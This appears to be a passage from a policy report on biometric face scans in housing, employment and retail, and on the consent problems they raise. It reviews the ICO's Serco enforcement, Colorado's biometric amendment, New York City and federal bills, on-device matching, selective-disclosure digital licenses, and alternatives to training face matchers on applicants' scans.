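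Solove criticizes the GDPR for treating consent as doubtful mainly in relationships such as those between employers and employees or doctors and patients. Companies can also describe a transaction in a way that makes more data seem necessary. For example, a letting agency could advertise an "identity-verified instant viewing" and then argue that the viewing requires a scan.

### Serco Leisure

The European Data Protection Board has concluded that employers can't rely on employees' consent for most uses of data at work, because of the imbalance of power between them. A UK case applied similar reasoning to time clocks. Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centers for local trusts, introduced biometric attendance checks in May 2017, according to DLA Piper. All 38 centers used face recognition, and two also scanned fingerprints.

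Serco Leisure, Serco Jersey and seven trusts unlawfully processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees. On February 23, 2024, the ICO issued nine enforcement notices that gave them three months to stop scanning employees and destroy any biometric data that the law didn't require them to keep.

Serco relied on its employment contracts and its legitimate interest in accurate attendance records, and had not asked for consent. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, Serco failed to establish either a lawful basis for the scans or the separate justification that biometric data requires. The ICO found that Serco had not shown why it needed face or finger scans when ID cards or fobs could record attendance less intrusively.

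The lack of a real choice still counted against Serco, which had presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid and had not proactively offered an alternative. Given the imbalance of power, the ICO thought employees were unlikely to feel able to say no. An alternative available only on request is therefore weak protection for workers who are afraid to ask. In Illinois, by contrast, a release that a worker signs as a condition of employment is valid.

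The ICO's order doesn't decide whether a landlord may require a scan. Tenants don't depend on a landlord in the same way that employees depend on an employer, and a landlord has to let in people whom nobody on the staff has met. The comparison between housing and work is closest for face recognition at the door of an apartment building, where the landlord already knows the residents and a key fob would work just as well.

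## Rules and designs that do not rely on consent

The UK regulator's order against Serco Leisure stopped the scans whether or not employees had agreed to them. Other measures protect people without relying on their consent. Some laws bar businesses from turning away people who refuse a scan, limit what companies can do with the data, or ban scans in certain places. Some technical designs keep the images from reaching the vendor.

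### Refusing a scan in Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1130* (2024) amended the state's privacy law, effective July 1, 2025. A company may not "refuse to provide a good or service to a consumer" because that person won't consent to the collection or use of a biometric identifier, such as a face template. It may refuse if the collection or use "is necessary to provide the good or service". A company also may not charge more or provide worse service because someone exercised their rights under the privacy law.

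For a rental tour, the dispute would be about the word "necessary", which the amendment doesn't define. A landlord could argue that nobody can safely offer an unstaffed tour without a face check. The renter could answer that the service is a viewing of the home, which an employee with a key can provide. AI training is an easier case, because a vendor can compare a selfie with a license without training on either. If a renter accepts the check but refuses to let the vendor train on her template, the landlord would struggle to justify turning her away.

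The amendment also bars companies from selling, leasing or trading biometric identifiers. A company may buy one only if it pays the person, the person consents, and the purchase is unrelated to any product or service the company provides to them. An AI developer could therefore pay volunteers for face scans, but a landlord probably couldn't offer tenants a rent discount in exchange for theirs.

Companies must delete an identifier once it has served its initial purpose, and no later than 24 months after the person's last interaction with them. They must also review at least once a year whether they still need it.

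These rules apply to a company that handles even one person's biometric data, so small landlords are not exempt. But they have several gaps:

- The privacy law protects Colorado residents, so someone in Texas looking for an apartment in Denver may not qualify.
- A photograph counts as biometric data only if the company uses it to identify someone. A vendor could argue that training a forgery detector on license photos doesn't do that.
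- The wider privacy law has exceptions for preventing fraud and for internal research to develop products, and a vendor could cite both.

Individuals can't sue under Colorado's biometric amendment, according to Inside Privacy's *Colorado Privacy Act Amended to Include Biometric Data Provisions*. A renter who loses a home depends on the attorney general or a district attorney to take up the case.

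### What Colorado employers may require

Colorado gives workers less protection than it gives renters. An employer may make consent a condition of employment for only four purposes: to control access to secure places and computer systems, to record the start and end of the working day, to improve workplace safety or security, and to protect the public in an emergency. The second purpose covers fingerprint time clocks, the subject of many lawsuits in Illinois, so Colorado employers can require the kind of scan that Serco had to stop using.

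For most other purposes, an employer needs the worker's consent, and the worker must be able to refuse without losing the job or suffering retaliation. These purposes would normally include training a vendor's face matcher. Employers also can't get consent to keep biometric data that they use to track workers' locations or the time they spend in an app.

The amendment counts contractors as employees, so it may cover gig drivers. It might not help a driver who objects to selfie checks, since the platform could call the checks a security measure. A further exception allows uses that workers can reasonably expect from their role, or applicants from a reasonable background check.

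### A key or a staffed tour

A more direct rule requires landlords to offer another way in. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 63* (2021) bars landlords from making a tenant use a "smart access system" to enter the tenant's own apartment. Such systems include key cards and phone apps as well as face recognition, so a tenant can insist on an ordinary key.

The rule doesn't cover the building's front door. The landlord needs a tenant's express consent before storing their facial data for use there, but the law doesn't specify how a tenant who refuses gets in.

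For tours, the alternative would usually be an employee who opens the door. If a staffed tour takes 45 minutes and the employee costs $30 an hour, each tour costs $22.50. A landlord who gives 1,000 tours a year would spend $2,250 a year if one renter in ten chose this option. Landlords whose houses are far apart would pay more for travel. Landlords could evade the rule by offering staffed tours only on weekday mornings two weeks later, so the rule would have to require a similar wait as well as the same price.

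Offering an alternative to a biometric scan does not protect the data of people who accept the scan, and a poorly designed alternative can create a new risk. For example, the licenses stolen from IDScan.net included some that people had handed to a clerk at a rental counter. A business avoids this risk if its employees only look at a license and hand it back, without recording it in a database.

### Limits on purpose and sale

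Even after a tenant agrees to an electronic entry system, New York City's tenant data law lets the landlord use the system's data only to open doors and to monitor entrances and common areas. The Illinois license law allows other uses with the holder's express permission, but the New York City law has no such exception. A landlord who trained a face matcher on residents' entry scans would violate the New York City law even if every resident had signed a release.

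It is less clear whether this rule binds the vendor. The rule applies to the owner "or an agent thereof", while the ban on selling data names third parties. A vendor could argue that the council deliberately left third parties out of the purpose rule. Tenants could reply that a company that runs the entry system for a landlord is the landlord's agent.

The landlord and the vendor must destroy the records of each entry within 90 days, unless they anonymize them. They must generally delete a tenant's stored face data within 90 days of the tenant moving out. But they may keep data they need to investigate fraud or to "identify and repair errors". The second exception could matter for training face matchers, because the photos they fail on are among the most useful for improving them.

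The law bars landlords and vendors from selling the data, which should keep it from data brokers, but lets them give it to police for an active investigation without a warrant. Tenants can sue under this law only over an unlawful sale, for either their losses or $200 to $1,000 per sale. If a landlord sold the data of 300 tenants once, the fixed damages would total $60,000 to $300,000. The law doesn't set a fine for using the data to train AI, though tenants may have claims under other laws.

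It has applied to buildings with existing systems since January 2023. It does not cover an identity check on a leasing website. If a face scan unlocks the door for a self-guided tour, a renter could argue that the scanner is part of an entry system and that the purpose limit applies.

### Bans in residential buildings

A bill now before the New York City Council, *NYC Council Introduction 428* (2026), would go further and remove face recognition from residential buildings. Its 2024 predecessor, the council's *Int. No. 425*, had the same aim and provided that landlords "shall not install, activate or use any biometric recognition technology that identifies tenants" or their guests. The committee postponed a decision on the current bill after a March hearing, and in November the campaign coalition Ban the Scan still listed it as introduced.

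Banning landlords from scanning tenants and their guests at the door would keep those scans from reaching training sets, data brokers and thieves, because nobody would collect them. But the ban probably wouldn't stop landlords from scanning people before an apartment tour, since they are neither tenants nor tenants' guests. The 2024 version also added no fine and no new right to sue. It let landlords keep a scanning system until they renewed a contract that conflicted with the ban, so a long contract signed early would delay the ban.

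The city's landlords oppose the bill. Avery (2026), in *The Real Estate Board of New York to The City Council Committee*, argues that biometric systems can protect tenants where there is a history of domestic violence or a protection order, and that each tenant should decide whether to take part. This is a serious argument for some buildings, but a camera would also scan guests and neighbors who never agreed, so individual consent isn't enough.

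State legislators have also proposed bans, including one on landlords' use of face recognition. A milder 2023 bill in the New York State Senate proposed halting new biometric entry systems in apartment buildings for three years while allowing existing ones to stay.

### Public housing

No federal law bars face recognition in public housing. The *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* would restrict it in federally subsidized housing, including private apartments whose owners receive federal rent assistance. Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the bill in April 2025, and it went to a House committee.

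Despite its title, the bill would ban only some uses of biometric recognition. Owners could not use it for surveillance, or for anything with an "adverse effect on the ability of a tenant to fairly access affordable housing". An owner could claim that a door scanner falls into neither category, and tenants would have to show otherwise, for example that it often locked them out. The bill doesn't specify who would enforce the restriction.

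HUD's 2023 rules for emergency safety grants exclude face recognition, and the fiscal 2025 grant round followed the same notice, according to PHADA's *HUD Accepting Applications for FY 25 Public Housing Emergency Safety and Security*. HUD expected to award $10 million in grants of up to $250,000. If every grant were that large, 40 of about 3,300 housing agencies would get one. An agency could still buy cameras with other money.

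HUD told the US Commission on Civil Rights in 2024 that it doesn't require agencies to have a face recognition policy and doesn't keep a list of those that use the technology, according to FedScoop's *Public housing reps want HUD guidance on facial recognition, GAO says*. Commission member Mondaire Jones said of residents: "You don't truly get to opt out of it." By December 2025, HUD had changed its position and told GAO that it would issue written guidance, though GAO still listed its recommendation as open.

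### Bans in shops and other public places

An ordinance in Portland, Oregon, has barred private companies from using face recognition in places of public accommodation, such as shops and restaurants, since January 2021, as the city announced on passing it. Violators may have to pay $1,000 a day, according to Akin Gump's *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*. The ordinance exempts people unlocking their own phones.

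The council in Syracuse, New York, voted unanimously for a similar measure in May 2026. The local news site Central Current describes it as a ban on biometric surveillance in most businesses, with an exemption for financial institutions. ID Tech Wire's *Syracuse passes biometric surveillance ban for public-facing businesses* (2026) reports that a business may scan people who have given explicit written consent. The measure is therefore close to a ban for a grocery store, which can hardly collect signatures at the door, but a landlord who already shows applicants a consent screen could comply by adding a few words to it.

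A stricter bill before the New York City Council, Int. 213, would bar businesses open to the public from using biometrics to identify or verify customers, and from selling the data. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 per intentional or reckless violation. According to Lane (2026), in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, by August 2026 the bill had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration, but not of the council's speaker. On November 13, the privacy group S.T.O.P. was still urging the council to pass such a ban.

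The table compares what these rules would do for a renter who refuses a scan before a tour.

| Rule | Status | Would it protect the renter? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado amendment | In force since July 2025 | Yes, unless the scan is "necessary" | State attorney general and district attorneys |
| New York City tenant data law | In force | Only if the scan is part of an entry system, and then only partly | Tenants, over sales of data |
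| New York City residential ban (Int. 428) | In committee | Probably not | No new remedy in the 2024 version |
| New York City business ban (Int. 213) | Pending | Possibly, if it covers leasing offices | Customers |
| Federal housing bill | Referred to committee in 2025 | Uncertain, and only in subsidized housing | Not specified |
| Portland ban | In force since 2021 | Possibly in a leasing office | People harmed by a violation |
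| Syracuse ordinance | Passed in May 2026 | Not clearly, since a landlord can ask for written consent | The city and affected people |

### Matching on the phone

A technical design can protect people in places without such laws. An iPhone with Face ID stores the owner's template in a protected part of the phone and gives an app only the result of the comparison. The app's maker has no face data to train on, sell or lose. It also faces less legal risk under Illinois law, as Samsung's successful defense shows.

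Letting residents carry their own face templates on a phone or card works well at an apartment door. The door device would compare each resident's face with the template they carry, instead of searching for a match among all residents, so the landlord would not need a gallery of their faces.

A first identity check is harder, because the landlord has to trust a result from a device the applicant controls. A fraudster could alter the app to report a match, or feed it a generated video instead of the camera's picture. Phone makers offer signed confirmation that an app is genuine, which makes altering the app harder but doesn't fully prevent the use of generated video. The vendor also can't catch someone who applies under several names unless it collects templates.

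Account sharing is the weakness of using a phone's own face unlock for repeated checks of gig workers. An iPhone allows a second appearance in Face ID, so two drivers could unlock the same phone. A platform that wants to know which of them is driving has a reason to require a selfie that it checks itself.

### Digital licenses that reveal one fact

Some states issue driver's licenses that people store on their phones. The international standard for these licenses lets the holder prove a single fact, such as being over 21, without revealing a name or birth date.

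For each field on the license, the state picks a random number r and computes

d = H(r, field, value)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The state signs the list of these codes. To prove that the holder is over 21, the phone sends the field "over 21", its value "true", the matching r, the list and the signature. The website recomputes d, finds it in the list and checks the signature. The phone also signs a fresh message with a secret key tied to the license, so a copy of the file is useless on another phone.

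The random number r stops the website from guessing the hidden fields. A century has only about 36,500 birth dates, and without r a computer could try them all in an instant.

A landlord usually needs to know more than a person's age, since someone who damages the property has to be identifiable. But the landlord could ask for a name and license number without the photo, address or birth date. The vendor would then have no license image to train on, and a thief could steal less data. The vendor could still send the name to a data broker.

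The design doesn't stop a landlord from requesting every field and refusing the tour if the renter declines, so it needs a rule that limits requests to what the transaction requires. Websites that receive the same list of codes could also recognize a returning visitor. States can reduce this risk by issuing single-use copies, and newer cryptographic methods can prove a fact without revealing the codes. People without smartphones would still need another option.

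### Deletion straight after the result

A vendor that has to see the images can delete them as soon as it has a result, as Persona does by default for age checks. Deletion prevents later training on the images and greatly reduces what a thief can steal. A vendor that runs 100,000 checks a month holds 3.6 million sets of images at any time if it keeps them for three years, about 300,000 if it deletes them after 90 days, and about 3,300 if it deletes them after one day.

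These figures assume a thief who copies everything once. An intruder who stays for five months, as IDScan.net says happened there, could also copy new images as they arrive. That would add 500,000 sets in each case, bringing the total to about 503,000 even with deletion after a day, and to 4.1 million with three-year storage.

Without stored images, landlords and vendors can't search for repeat faces, and they lose evidence that could settle a dispute, including one in which the renter says the software was wrong. Keeping images only of people who failed the check would preserve that evidence, but it would put honest people whom the software wrongly rejected at greater risk of having their images stolen.

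Outsiders can't easily confirm that biometric data has been deleted, because copies may remain in backups or with subprocessors. A regulator can inspect a vendor's systems and a client can require an audit in its contract, but most renters can do neither.

### Training without applicants' scans

If vendors could train good models on other data, they would have much less reason to keep applicants' images. Generated faces now come close to replacing web photos in some tests. In *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation* (2025), Wu and colleagues compared face matchers trained on generated faces with one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a standard research set of about 490,000 real photos. The matcher trained on 12 million generated images of 300,000 invented people was more accurate than the CASIA-WebFace one on average across five tests with real faces.

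The generated set was about 24 times as large as CASIA-WebFace, which is small compared with the sets companies use, so this doesn't show that generated faces match the best real data. The generator also learned from photos of real people. A vendor that switches to generated faces avoids training on its applicants' faces but still depends on other people's, often taken from the web.

Vendors can also pay people. In 2025, Sony AI released a set of 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures. The set is meant for testing models for bias, and a training set would have to be much larger. Shi and Jain's collection covers 53,591 cardholders. Paying that many people $20 each would cost a vendor about $1.1 million before other expenses, roughly a quarter of what Incode agreed to pay in its Illinois settlement.

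Payment doesn't guarantee a free choice either. In 2019 the New York *Daily News* reported that contractors collecting face scans for Google had offered $5 gift cards and sought out homeless people with dark skin. Google wanted the scans to help its phones recognize a wider range of faces. A fair program would have to explain clearly how it would use the scans and pay enough that it didn't depend on people's desperation.

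### Whether less real data would increase errors

The strongest reason to keep training on applicants' data is that stopping could increase errors for groups that are rare in other datasets. Wu and colleagues' results support this concern: models trained on generated people were more biased than models trained on real people, even though the best model trained on generated people had higher average accuracy. A landlord who switched to such a model could reject more honest renters from some groups.

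Even if a rule limits the use of scans from applicants who had no real choice, a vendor can still collect real faces by recruiting and paying people from the groups its model serves worst. Applicants' scans may not include enough people from those groups, and they also leave out people who have no smartphone or ID and those who gave up after several failed attempts.

A vendor should have to test a new model on volunteers from different groups before replacing the old one, and publish the results. If the new model is worse for some groups, there is a case for a temporary exception that lets the vendor use real scans only to fix that problem. Meanwhile, a renter whom the software doesn't recognize can still see the home if the landlord has to offer a staffed tour.
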